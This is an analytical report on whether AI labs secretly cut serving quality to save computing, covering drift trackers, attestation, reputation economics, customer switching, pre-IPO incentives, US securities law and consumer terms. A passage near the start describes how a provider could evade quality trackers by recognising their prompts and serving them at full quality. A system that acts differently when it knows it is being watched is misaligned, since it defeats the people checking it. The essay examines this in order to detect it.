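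Even a perfect API tracker would have missed the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, which Anthropic says did not affect the API. The tracker MarginLab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code itself. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must reach 13.8 points to be statistically significant with one day's results. The threshold falls to 4.8 points after a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 points after four weeks (1,400 tasks). A real drop equal to the threshold would be detected only about half the time.

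Anthropic's word limits in Claude Code lasted four days, long enough for MarginLab to run about 200 tasks. With that many, the threshold would be about seven points, so the tracker would probably have missed the 3% drop that Anthropic later measured. Running more tasks would make smaller drops detectable, but it would also cost more. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention an earlier tracker, DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

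A lab could also evade trackers in the way Cai and colleagues describe, by recognizing their prompts, serving those at full quality and cutting costs elsewhere. Random-number prompts are especially easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues built a simple filter that caught all 13 of their obvious prompts and three of four disguised ones. A lab caught giving trackers special treatment would find it hard to claim an innocent mistake, which may deter it more than the difficulty of evasion does.

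### Proof from the provider

A lab could make checking much easier. The cheapest step would be to return log-probabilities, so customers could run their own trackers. The lab could also supply a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Another system, TOPLOC, uses compact digital fingerprints and is much faster, but it also needs the provider's cooperation.

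Hardware attestation is more practical for a busy service. Recent Nvidia chips can run a model inside a protected area that the operator cannot secretly alter. In a typical design, the hardware computes a hash, a short code that changes if the software or weights change, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer installed. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one. The customer then has to trust the chipmaker, rather than the lab, about what is running.

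The slowdown from this protection appears manageable. In a 2025 test, Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip, with 64 requests at once. Protection reduced tokens per second by 2.9% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. A leading model that runs across many chips could slow down by a different amount.

Attestation could work for closed models too, because a lab can publish a hash of the weights without revealing them. If the hash had not changed since launch, customers would know that the weights were still the same. They would not know whether the lab had lowered the default reasoning effort or routed some requests elsewhere, unless the protected area also contained the settings and the router.

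Checking the serving software is harder. Cai and colleagues say that attestation needs open-source components so that outsiders can connect a hash to code they have inspected, but a lab may want to keep its code secret. An independent auditor could inspect it privately. Labs also update this software often. Every update would produce a new hash, even if it only made the model faster, so someone would still have to test whether the answers had got worse.

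## How much does the risk of losing customers restrain a lab?

Customers can leave when they think a model has got worse, without needing proof, so the fear of losing them may restrain a lab even when no outsider could prove that it had cut quality. Long before AI models were on sale, economists worked out how well this restraint works by studying goods whose quality buyers cannot check before buying.

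### The theory of reputation

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market without courts. A seller promises high quality but can deliver something cheaper. Buyers discover the cheating after one purchase and tell everyone else, and nobody trusts the seller again. Even then, sellers may cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because they have no future profit to lose. Sellers keep their promise only if the present value of the profit from future honest sales exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Buyers must therefore pay more than the cost of production, and Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money".

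Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reaches a similar result. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), allows for buyers who do not always notice. In that model, a seller stays honest if

m ≥ (r/d) × s

where m is the profit from honest service in each period, s is what the seller would save by cheating, r is the interest rate per period and d is the chance that buyers find out. If the chance of detection halves, the profit needed to keep the seller honest doubles. A longer wait before buyers can react has a similar effect, because r then covers more time.

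Anthropic passes this test easily, but the result is far too reassuring because it depends on every customer leaving forever once they learn that the lab has cut its serving costs. Few people would do that over slightly worse answers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's gross profit was $13.88 billion, and cutting its serving costs by 10% would have saved $240 million, so m was about 58 times s. If every customer did leave forever, then at an interest rate of 10% a year, a one in 7,000 chance of detection each month would be enough to deter the cut.

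### How many customers would have to leave?

A more realistic condition allows for some customers staying. The cut loses money on average if

d × x × G > S

where x is the share of revenue that leaves if customers find out, G is the lab's gross profit over the time they stay away, and S is the total saving. The table uses Anthropic's first-half figures. It assumes that the cut lasts for six months, that the customers who leave then stay away for another six, and that the number of tokens per answer does not change.

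| Situation | Gain from the cut | Loss of revenue that cancels it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customers are certain to find out | $240 million | 1.7% |
| One chance in four that they find out | $240 million | 6.9% |
| One chance in ten | $240 million | 17% |
| Certain to find out, half of revenue locked in | $240 million | 3.5% of the other half |
| Certain to find out, capacity short | $1.8 billion | 13% |
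| One chance in four, capacity short | $1.8 billion | 52% |

A shortage of capacity changes the answer most. If each token takes 10% less computing, the same hardware can produce 11% more tokens. With enough customers waiting to buy the extra tokens at full price, Anthropic would have earned another $1.8 billion instead of saving $240 million. The table's 13% understates the temptation, because waiting customers could also replace those who leave.

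The lab has more reason for caution if lost customers stay away longer. Losing them for two years instead of six months costs it four times as much, so every percentage in the table falls by three quarters. Klein and Leffler also point out that a seller expecting growth has more to lose. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Any customer Anthropic drove away in 2025 would have cost it far more than that customer's bills at the time suggested.

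Its largest customers matter even more. According to Sacra, five of them provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or 5% each on average. Losing one of them for six months would cost the lab nearly three times the $240 million. Large customers can also afford to run thousands of test tasks, so they are probably the most likely to notice a small decline.

Price competition weakens this restraint because lower prices shrink the profit that gives a lab a reason to protect its reputation. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price of a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68, after OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices. If Anthropic had sold the same tokens in the first half for 41% less, with the same costs, its gross profit would have been about half as large and the break-even loss would have risen from 1.7% to 3.3%.

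### Can customers leave?

Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their usage or terminate with little or no notice. But Anthropic has been promoting multi-year minimum commitments. A customer who has signed one still owes the minimum even if the model gets worse, so Anthropic would lose revenue mainly when the contract came up for renewal.

These commitments are still small compared with revenue. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September 2026, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. That is less than its revenue in the third quarter alone, and some of it may be spread over several years. Quarterly revenue grew by 47% while the commitments grew by 28%, so contracts covered a smaller share of the business than before.

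Anthropic's own purchases are far less flexible. It owes $69.8 billion for computing and leases in the year after September 2026, about five times its contracted revenue. Klein and Leffler argue that such long-term obligations act as collateral, because a seller that loses its customers must still pay. The collateral is worth less during a chip shortage, because a lab that could resell its spare chips at a good price would lose less when customers left. Cutting quality is also most profitable during a shortage.

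The best public data on switching come from Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for American businesses. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that about 4% of business customers cancelled each month at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At that rate, a lab would lose about 39% of its business customers in a year. But 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI, and Ramp concluded that businesses were mostly adding Anthropic rather than replacing OpenAI.

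Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that by May, 52% of the businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic used both. It also found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding unless many of them came from vendors other than OpenAI or kept their old subscriptions.

A lab that quietly cuts its running costs at the expense of quality takes a greater risk when its customers also pay a competitor. A business with accounts at two labs can move some of its work in an afternoon without cancelling either. Apps also commonly use several models at once, as Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* from records of the marketplace OpenRouter. But models are not fully interchangeable. Some new releases drew users from competitors, while others mainly attracted new users, which suggests that different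 models suit different work. A customer whose work is especially well suited to one model may put up with a modest decline in its quality.

Investment analysts disagree about how easily companies could replace Claude Code. PitchBook's analyst note argues that companies have built it so deeply into their software testing, release and compliance processes that they would not switch to a better model elsewhere. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching to OpenAI's Codex "minimal". Both could be right about different customers, since a small team can change tools far more easily than a bank that has spent months approving one.

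### Did customers leave after the incidents?

There is little sign that businesses left Anthropic after either of its well-known declines in quality. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reports that the share of businesses in Ramp's data that paid Anthropic rose by 2.1 percentage points to 14.3% in October 2025, the month after the serving faults ended. In April 2026, when complaints about Claude Code peaked, the share rose by 3.8 points to 34.4% and passed OpenAI's for the first time. In the article announcing that lead, Ramp's economist listed "Claude has gotten worse" as a threat to Anthropic.

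A later edition of the index, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, showed Anthropic still gaining, at 42.4% against OpenAI's 39.5%. Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) reports that OpenAI was catching up by August. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) takes this as evidence that businesses switch AI providers easily in response to performance, price and restrictions on data.

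The index counts whether a business pays a lab at all, so a company that halved its use of Claude would still count as a customer. It also doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have grown without the faults. Revenue might be more informative, and Anthropic's revenue growth did slow in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a rough patch in Claude's quality compared with its competitors, meaning that people disliked several new Claude models and admired GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz also mentions concerns about data retention and a possible summer lull, and Anthropic had cut its prices as well. The slowdown therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a model getting worse after release.

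The evidence for individual subscribers is mostly anecdotal. Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users of Claude Code said they had cancelled, but gives no total.

Some of the damage from a decline in quality may appear only later. In City AM's *Claude was the nice guy of AI*, a company that sells AI agents says its customers complained that the agents had become slow and inconsistent. It blamed delays and outages at Anthropic and what it saw as a decline in Claude's answers. The company then redesigned its systems so that it could change providers at any moment. A customer like this may keep paying the lab as much as before, but the lab could lose that business within hours of the next decline.

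### When the restraint fails

Customers gain little by leaving a lab if the alternatives are no better. OpenAI ran short of capacity in July and September 2026, months after Anthropic did, so a customer who left Anthropic because of its shortage could have run into OpenAI's, and would have found OpenAI's service just as hard to check. Open-weight models partly avoid this problem because many companies can host them. Ramp noted in its article on the April figures that some of its fastest-growing vendors were platforms that host such models.

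A lab may also be glad to lose some customers. At the earlier illustrative cost of $7.50 per million output tokens, a subscriber on Anthropic's $200 plan costs more than the fee after about 27 million output tokens in a month. According to Fortune, Anthropic's head of growth said that usage had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its plans. The lab saves money when such a subscriber leaves, and it saves the most on the heaviest users, who are often the first to notice a decline in quality.

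But heavy users influence other buyers. Stella Laurenzo's complaint spread widely partly because she was a senior director at AMD and had thousands of session files to analyse. Companies that pay by the token may read such complaints too, so a lab that counted only heavy users' subscriptions would badly underestimate the revenue it could lose by angering them.

Customers can't tell whether a model's answers got worse because of a bug or because the lab cut costs. If they forgive bugs, a lab can cut costs deliberately and hope that people blame a bug. But worse answers can drive customers away even if they don't know the cause. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where buyers can judge quality only imperfectly, even after using a product. Better firms still ended up with more customers, because fewer people left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in others.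 The same pressure gives labs a reason to prevent bugs as well as to avoid cuts that make answers worse.

### When customers blame the wrong lab

Customers can also punish a lab for something it did not do. BridgeMind accused Anthropic of weakening Opus 4.6 on the basis of a faulty comparison, and Axios raised the possibility that some users had become harder to impress. Mistaken suspicion can weaken the restraint, because a lab has less to gain from being honest if customers sometimes leave honest labs too.

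The condition for a cut to lose money then becomes

(d − f) × x × G > S

where f is the chance that customers blame the lab even if it has changed nothing. Suppose they would blame it 30% of the time after a cut and 20% of the time without one. The cut adds only ten percentage points to the risk, so the break-even loss in the Anthropic example is 17% of revenue, compared with about 6% if nobody ever blamed an honest lab.

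False accusations may also discourage labs from making harmless savings. A lab could have good evidence that 8-bit weights leave a model's answers as accurate as before, yet avoid using them because it expects users to blame the switch for every later mistake. Or it could use them without saying so, which would make the next accusation easier to believe. Better public tests would help expose real declines and clear labs that had not caused any.

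### Postmortems, changelogs and resets

After a model's quality declines, a lab can try to win back trust by explaining what happened. A detailed postmortem helps customers tell an accidental fault from a deliberate cut to save money, and gives them dates and causes to compare with their own records. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems also included unflattering admissions, such as its choice of a default setting that its own tests had found slightly less intelligent. These admissions make the account more credible than a general assurance, although Anthropic chose what to include and outsiders could not inspect its servers.

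A postmortem can repair less of the damage if it comes late. Anthropic gave its full explanation seven weeks after the first change, and Fortune reports that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. Ramp, however, praised Anthropic for responding swiftly and cited its reset of usage limits. Business customers who read about the problem afterwards may have judged the response more kindly than developers who had been told during those weeks to change a setting.

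A public changelog can work faster because the lab uses it to tell customers about a deliberate change when it happens. It helps only if customers read it and the lab explains what they might lose. "Default effort changed to medium" means little to someone who does not know that lower effort can make hard programming tasks fail more often. Anthropic had listed its changes, but many users still felt that it had hidden them. A lab also cannot list a fault it has not noticed.

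A usage reset is more persuasive than an apology because the lab gives something up. It is especially convincing from a lab accused of saving computing, because it gives customers more of what the lab is short of. But it compensates people unevenly. Someone who had just reached a weekly limit gets almost an extra week of use, while someone whose allowance had renewed that morning gets almost nothing. Customers who pay by the token, who account for 79% of Anthropic's revenue, have no allowance to reset and would need credits or refunds for the tokens they had wasted.

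All three remedies leave customers relying on the lab's word about what it is running now. Sacra reports that in November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Secretly substituting another model would be much riskier for a lab that used such a system, but a proof about the weights alone would not show whether the lab had lowered the reasoning effort. Anthropic describes FlashProve as intermediate research and has no plans to deploy it.

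## Does the pressure rise before a funding round or listing, and what must investors be told?

Cutting serving costs improves a lab's accounts at once, while customers who get worse answers may take months to leave. A lab about to sell shares might find the cut more tempting than usual, because investors will judge the lab largely on its last few quarters and many of the customers it annoys may not leave until after the sale. US securities law limits what the lab can hide from the people buying its shares, but does not forbid the cut.

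### How a valuation multiplies a small saving

A 10% cut in Anthropic's serving costs would have saved $240 million in the first half of 2026, or $480 million over a full year. If investors valued the company at a hypothetical 30 times its annual operating profit and expected the saving to last, the cut would add $14.4 billion to its value.

Anthropic's real valuation was $1.5 trillion when it priced its shares, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), so the gain would have been about 1%. Anthropic sold 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). A price 1% higher would have raised another $916 million, nearly four times what the cut would have saved in half a year.

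Investors ask about margins. PitchBook (2026) listed gross margin among five things investors still needed to know before accepting an earlier valuation of $965 billion. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the part of the S-1 written for investors, describes the company as focused on improving its revenue per dollar of computing. Giving subscribers less computing raises that ratio, but shortening the model's reasoning for customers who pay by the token usually lowers it.

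### What other companies have cut

Finance researchers use the term "real earnings management" for changes a company makes to its business, rather than its bookkeeping, to report a higher profit. *Earnings Management Through Real Activities Manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) looked for it among American companies that had narrowly avoided a loss, with profits of less than 0.5% of their assets. The study estimated what companies with similar sales in the same industry and year normally spent on research, advertising and administration, then measured how far each company departed from that. Relative to this norm, companies that had narrowly avoided a loss spent about 6% of their assets less than the others did. Their production costs were also higher by about 5% of assets, which suggests that they made extra goods to spread fixed costs over more units.

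The companies Roychowdhury studied were trying to avoid a loss, and many weren't selling shares. In *Do Insiders Manipulate Earnings When They Sell Their Shares in an Initial Public Offering?*, Darrough and Rangan (2005) found that companies whose managers sold more of their own shares in the IPO tended to cut research spending that year. Cohen and Zarowin (2010) found similar behaviour among listed companies issuing more shares, and found that spending cuts were followed by a larger decline in performance than bookkeeping choices were.

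These studies infer manipulation from unusual spending, but a company may have good reasons to spend less. Ball and Shivakumar (2008), by contrast, found that British companies kept more conservative accounts when they went public, probably because more people were checking them. Still, the research makes the worry about AI labs reasonable, because a company can cut reasoning effort, like research spending, this quarter and not face the consequences until later.

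The motive that Darrough and Rangan identified seems to have been weak at Anthropic's IPO. Existing holders sold only 2% of the shares on offer, worth about $2 billion. Employees who sell later will care about the price then, so the pressure may last well beyond the listing. Public shareholders have little power to add to the pressure, because Anthropic gave its founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust generally chooses most of the board.

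### Growth may matter more than margin

At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, investors were paying about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. That price makes sense only if they expect revenue to keep rising steeply. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, says the biggest open question about the company's finances is why its growth has slowed. Kahn quotes Anthropic's warning that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the computing it has ordered.

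Investors' reaction to Anthropic's third-quarter figures gives a rough idea of how much growth is worth. In mid-October, news reports said that revenue had grown by about 45% in the quarter, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz writes that the estimate of the company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. According to Parekh, some investors were by then discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, down from $2 trillion. Even 4% of $1.5 trillion is $60 billion, about four times the gain from the 10% cut in serving costs. The comparison is imperfect because the same reports also gave a lower profit margin.

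If the valuation is proportional to expected revenue, losing 1% of that revenue cancels the whole gain from the cut. Such a loss is more likely when a rival is preparing its own listing. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes OpenAI courting developers who were frustrated with Claude that spring, as both companies headed for IPOs.

The argument from growth depends on how soon customers react. If they take six months to notice a cut and leave, the prospectus could show the full saving before any revenue is lost. Users began complaining about Claude Code within days of the change on 4 March, so a lab could not count on hiding a cut of that size for a whole quarter. A cut that lowered success rates by two or three percent might well go unnoticed for a quarter. The pressure before a listing therefore probably favours small cuts over large ones, especially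 at labs that depend on subscriptions.

### The incidents and the timetable

Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June, four days after announcing a $65 billion private funding round (Anthropic, 2026). The table lists its financing alongside the main changes to its service.

| Date in 2026 | Financing | Service |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | | Lowers default effort in Claude Code |
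| 26 March | | Memory bug begins |
| 31 March | First quarter ends | |
| 7 April | | Restores default effort |
| 10 April | | Fixes memory bug |
| 16–20 April | | Limits the length of answers |
| 6 and 13 May | | Raises usage limits |
| 28 May | Announces private round | |
| 1 June | Submits draft S-1 | |
| 30 June | Second quarter ends | |
| 30 September | Third quarter ends | |
| 26 October | Files S-1 publicly | |
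| 2 November | Adds third-quarter results | |
| 18 November | Prices shares at $83 | |

Anthropic lowered the effort for the last 28 days of the first quarter, the last full quarter before the private round, and restored it a week after the quarter ended. Someone could read a motive into that timing.

But the saving was too small to have changed Anthropic's accounts much. Even if the change had halved the cost of every token Anthropic served during those 28 days, and half of the first-half serving cost fell in the first quarter, the saving would have been less than $190 million. Both assumptions are generous, since the change affected only one product. Parekh's figures imply an operating loss of about $1.7 billion for that quarter. Anthropic then restored the effort, raised usage limits and reported its first operating profit in the second quarter, so its accounts improved most while it was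 giving subscribers more.

Such coincidences are also easy to find. Between 1 March and 18 November 2026, about 79% of days fell within the 90 days before one of the financing events in the table, excluding quarter ends. An incident on a random date in that period would therefore have had roughly a four in five chance of looking suspicious. The serving faults of August and September 2025 also overlapped with a funding round, announced by Anthropic on 2 September 2025, but nobody has shown that they saved it money.

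A better test would check across many labs whether quality falls more often before funding rounds than at other times. Internal messages explaining a particular decision would be even stronger evidence.

OpenAI's timetable is even less useful as a test. OpenAI confirmed its own confidential filing on 8 June but had not decided when to list (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). In late October, Parekh wrote that the listing was expected in 2027. A company can spend a year or more between filing and listing, and every fault during that time will have come "before the IPO". OpenAI's most visible change in the weeks after filing was to suspend its five-hour usage limit, which probably raised its costs.

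### A costly third quarter

Anthropic had perhaps its strongest reason to save computing in the third quarter, the last full quarter before it priced its shares, because it was renting expensive short-term capacity. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, and Nolan reports that the company attributed this mainly to those rentals.

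The rentals were only part of the cause of the loss. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) reports that computing rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, and that Anthropic also booked a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion if computing had stayed at 48% of revenue, or about $1.4 billion if it had not booked the donation charge. Nolan notes that profit before stock-based pay and the donation charges rose slightly in dollars but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue.

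Anthropic accepted a lower margin just before its listing by paying for the rentals, which suggests it wasn't trying to make the quarter look as profitable as possible. It could still have made smaller savings that nobody noticed. But if serving cost 15% of revenue, as in the first half, cutting that cost by 10% would have saved about $250 million, less than half the operating loss. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could afford to wait. A lab about to run out of money would be under much more pressure.

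Investors knew about the loss before they bought. When Anthropic published the quarter's results on 2 November, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still left the price range blank. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company later set a range of $70 to $78 and sold the shares at $83. A poor margin evidently did not stop investors from paying a high price, although a better margin might have raised the price further.

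### What a prospectus must contain

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky. It discourages generic warnings, and if the risk factors run longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 94 pages (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

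Item 303, which covers management's discussion of the results, requires a company to explain the underlying reasons for material changes in its accounts. The company must also describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income, and disclose known events that are reasonably likely to change the relationship between costs and revenue. The purpose is to let investors know when past results are a poor guide to future ones.

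SEC staff review the registration statement before it takes effect, but they don't check the company's servers or vouch for the statement's accuracy. Much of the enforcement comes from investors who sue afterwards, which they can do in three main ways.

Investors can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if a registration statement contained a material falsehood, or omitted a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep its statements from misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot. An investor who bought Anthropic shares at $83 and sold them at $70 before suing could recover up to $13 a share, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause.

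Under Section 11, courts judge a registration statement as it stood when it took effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November. Mowshowitz rejects claims that the company was hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of the October filing, since the quarter had ended only 26 days before. The omission no longer mattered under Section 11 once the company had added the results.

Section 12(a)(2) lets investors recover from whoever sold them shares through a misleading prospectus or related oral statement. The seller is not liable if it did not know of the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. In *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995), the Supreme Court limited these claims to public offerings.

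Private rounds fall under Rule 10b-5, which covers any purchase or sale of a security. It prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. Investors who sue must prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly, that they relied on what it told them, and that this caused their loss. Items 105 and 303 don't apply to a typical private round, so investors have to ask for the information they want and negotiate written assurances about it.

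Anthropic's listing combined a registered public offering with a $26 billion sale of unregistered shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those companies paid the same $83 a share as public buyers but cannot sue under Section 11 over the unregistered shares. Buyers on the stock exchange can also lose that protection if they cannot trace their shares to the registered offering, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing becomes harder once employees start selling unregistered shares in the same market.

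### Silence, half-truths and risks that have already happened

The difference between silence and a half-truth decided *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur type that new international rules would sharply restrict at sea. Macquarie did not discuss the rules in its public filings. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell by about 41%. The investment firm Moab sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that Item 303 had required a warning.

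The Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements, even if Item 303 required the company to speak. Investors must identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he admits only to having had dessert, but not if he says nothing. The Court also noted that Congress wrote Section 11 so that leaving out a required fact can be enough for liability. On this point, Section 12(a)(2) is worded more like Rule 10b-5, so a claim under it based on silence alone is less certain.

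A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let a claim proceed over a privacy flaw in the social network Google+. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had found the flaw but told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The same court let a similar claim proceed in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that users' data might be misused, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained such data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Facebook had paid $100 million in 2019 to settle an SEC case about the same warnings.

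Other courts have been less sympathetic to investors. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors describe possible future events rather than present conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so courts would probably apply the Ninth Circuit's view to many federal claims against them.

A lab that had already cut effort to save capacity would therefore take a legal risk if it told investors only that shortages "could" affect the quality of its service. The risk is much smaller if investors already know what happened. Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code problems six months before the public S-1, so it would be hard to argue that the company had concealed them.

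### A lab that halves its reasoning before filing

Imagine a lab with quarterly revenue of $2 billion, all from flat subscriptions, and quarterly serving costs of $800 million. At the start of the last quarter before its filing, it halves the reasoning behind each answer without announcing it. As in the earlier contract example, this cuts output from 4,500 tokens to 2,500. Suppose that costs fall in proportion and nobody cancels that quarter.

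| | Previous quarter | Quarter before filing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $2,000 million | $2,000 million |
| Serving costs | $800 million | $444 million |
| Gross profit | $1,200 million | $1,556 million |
| Gross margin | 60% | 78% |

The lab reports the new margin accurately and doesn't mention the change. Under Section 11, investors could argue that Item 303 required the lab to explain why its costs had fallen so much, and to warn them if it knew the saving might not last. They would not have to prove intent. Under Rule 10b-5, they would need a misleading statement, and an accurate margin might not count as one. If the lab had written that the margin rose because "our models became more efficient", that would be a good example of a half-truth.

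In every case, the missing fact must be material. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. A 30% rise in gross profit easily matters to investors, but the lab could argue that they already know about it and don't need to know about an engineering setting.

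Much then depends on whether the saving will last. If careful tests show that the model answers equally well with half the reasoning, the lab has found a real efficiency, and investors lose little by not knowing the details. But if tests show a clear decline, complaints have doubled and more subscribers are cancelling, the lab knows that it may have to choose between losing revenue and restoring the reasoning. Investors would want to know that before relying on a 78% margin. A message proposing to restore the reasoning after the listing would be worse, because it would show that the lab knew the quarter was unrepresentative and could help to prove intent under Rule 10b-5.

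The same cut would be much harder to call material at Anthropic, where only about a fifth of first-half revenue came from customers who do not pay by use. If serving them cost 15% of what they paid, cutting that cost by the same 44% would have saved about $210 million over the half-year, or 1.5% of gross profit. Accountants often start from a threshold of 5%, although SEC staff warned in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999) that a smaller amount can matter if it hides a trend or turns a loss into a profit. About $100 million a quarter would not have made the difference between an operating loss and a profit at Anthropic in either the second or the third quarter.

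A small saving could still matter if making it broke a promise that customers relied on. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it never intentionally degrades its models. If internal records showed that it had done so to save money, investors might care more about the customers who would leave if they found out than about the amount saved.

### What Anthropic told investors about capacity and quality

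Anthropic states in its prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, that its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" leading models depends on access to enormous and growing amounts of specialized computing. Kahn reports that the company also warns it may have to lower its token prices.

Most of the warnings Nolan discusses about Anthropic's models concern safety. Anthropic tells investors that its models could take harmful actions without human intervention and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It also warns that misaligned behaviour could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems, because the models write much of its code. Mowshowitz points to a passage on data-retention problems with its Fable models. These problems could put off some customers even if the models' answers are good.

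Investors can't tell from warnings about scarce computing how a lab divides the computing it has. A lab that rents more chips, one that tightens usage limits and one that shortens its models' reasoning could all publish the same risk factor. Investors could distinguish them more easily if labs reported how many tokens they served, the average number per task and any material change in default settings. Anthropic's filing omits the number of tokens the company processes, as Strauss and O'Reilly complained. Without that number, an investor who sees serving costs fall cannot tell whether each token became cheaper to produce or subscribers received fewer of them.

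## What do a lab's contracts let it change?

Investors can sue over what a prospectus left out, but customers who want to challenge worse answers have to start with the terms they accepted at signup. In the United States, those terms let a lab change almost anything about the service.

A customer's contract terms depend on their plan. Anthropic applies consumer terms to its Free, Pro and Max plans and commercial terms to its API, Team and Enterprise plans, so two programmers who both use Claude Code can have different rights.

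### Consumer terms in the United States

In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic reserves the right to "modify, suspend, or discontinue" its services "at any time without notice", and disclaims liability for doing so. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same version still in force on 21 October 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are milder. The company says it is continuously working to improve its services and may update them "accordingly". The Google column below is based on Google's general terms of May 2024.

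| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to change the service | May update it | May modify, suspend or end it | May add or remove features and change limits |
| Notice if the service gets worse | None promised | None promised | Reasonable notice of material harm, except in emergencies |
| Refunds | Only if the law requires one or OpenAI discontinues the service | Only if the law requires one or Anthropic ends a subscription without a breach by the customer | Left to each product's terms |
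| Promise of quality | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | Reasonable skill and care |
| Most the customer can recover | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is more |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration, with 30 days to opt out | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County |

OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes "to these Terms" that materially hurt the customer, but lowering the default reasoning effort changes the service, not the terms. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also promise 30 days' notice before they raise the price of a subscription. Delivering a fifth less for the same $200 is equivalent to raising the price to $250, but neither company has promised to warn US subscribers about such a cut.

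Anthropic's pledge never to intentionally degrade its models probably doesn't help a customer claiming breach of contract. The company made the pledge in status notices and postmortems, not in its terms, which state that they are the entire agreement. The pledge matters more for a claim of false advertising.

The rules on disputes matter because each customer loses too little to justify suing alone. Suppose the lower default in Claude Code made a $200-a-month subscription worth 10% less for the 34 days it lasted. Each subscriber would have lost about $23, and 100,000 subscribers together would have lost $2.3 million. Anthropic's US consumer terms contain no arbitration clause or class-action waiver, so its subscribers could try to sue as a group. OpenAI's subscribers agree to bring claims individually. They can opt out of arbitration, but it is unclear whether that also frees them from the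 ban on class actions.

### Business terms

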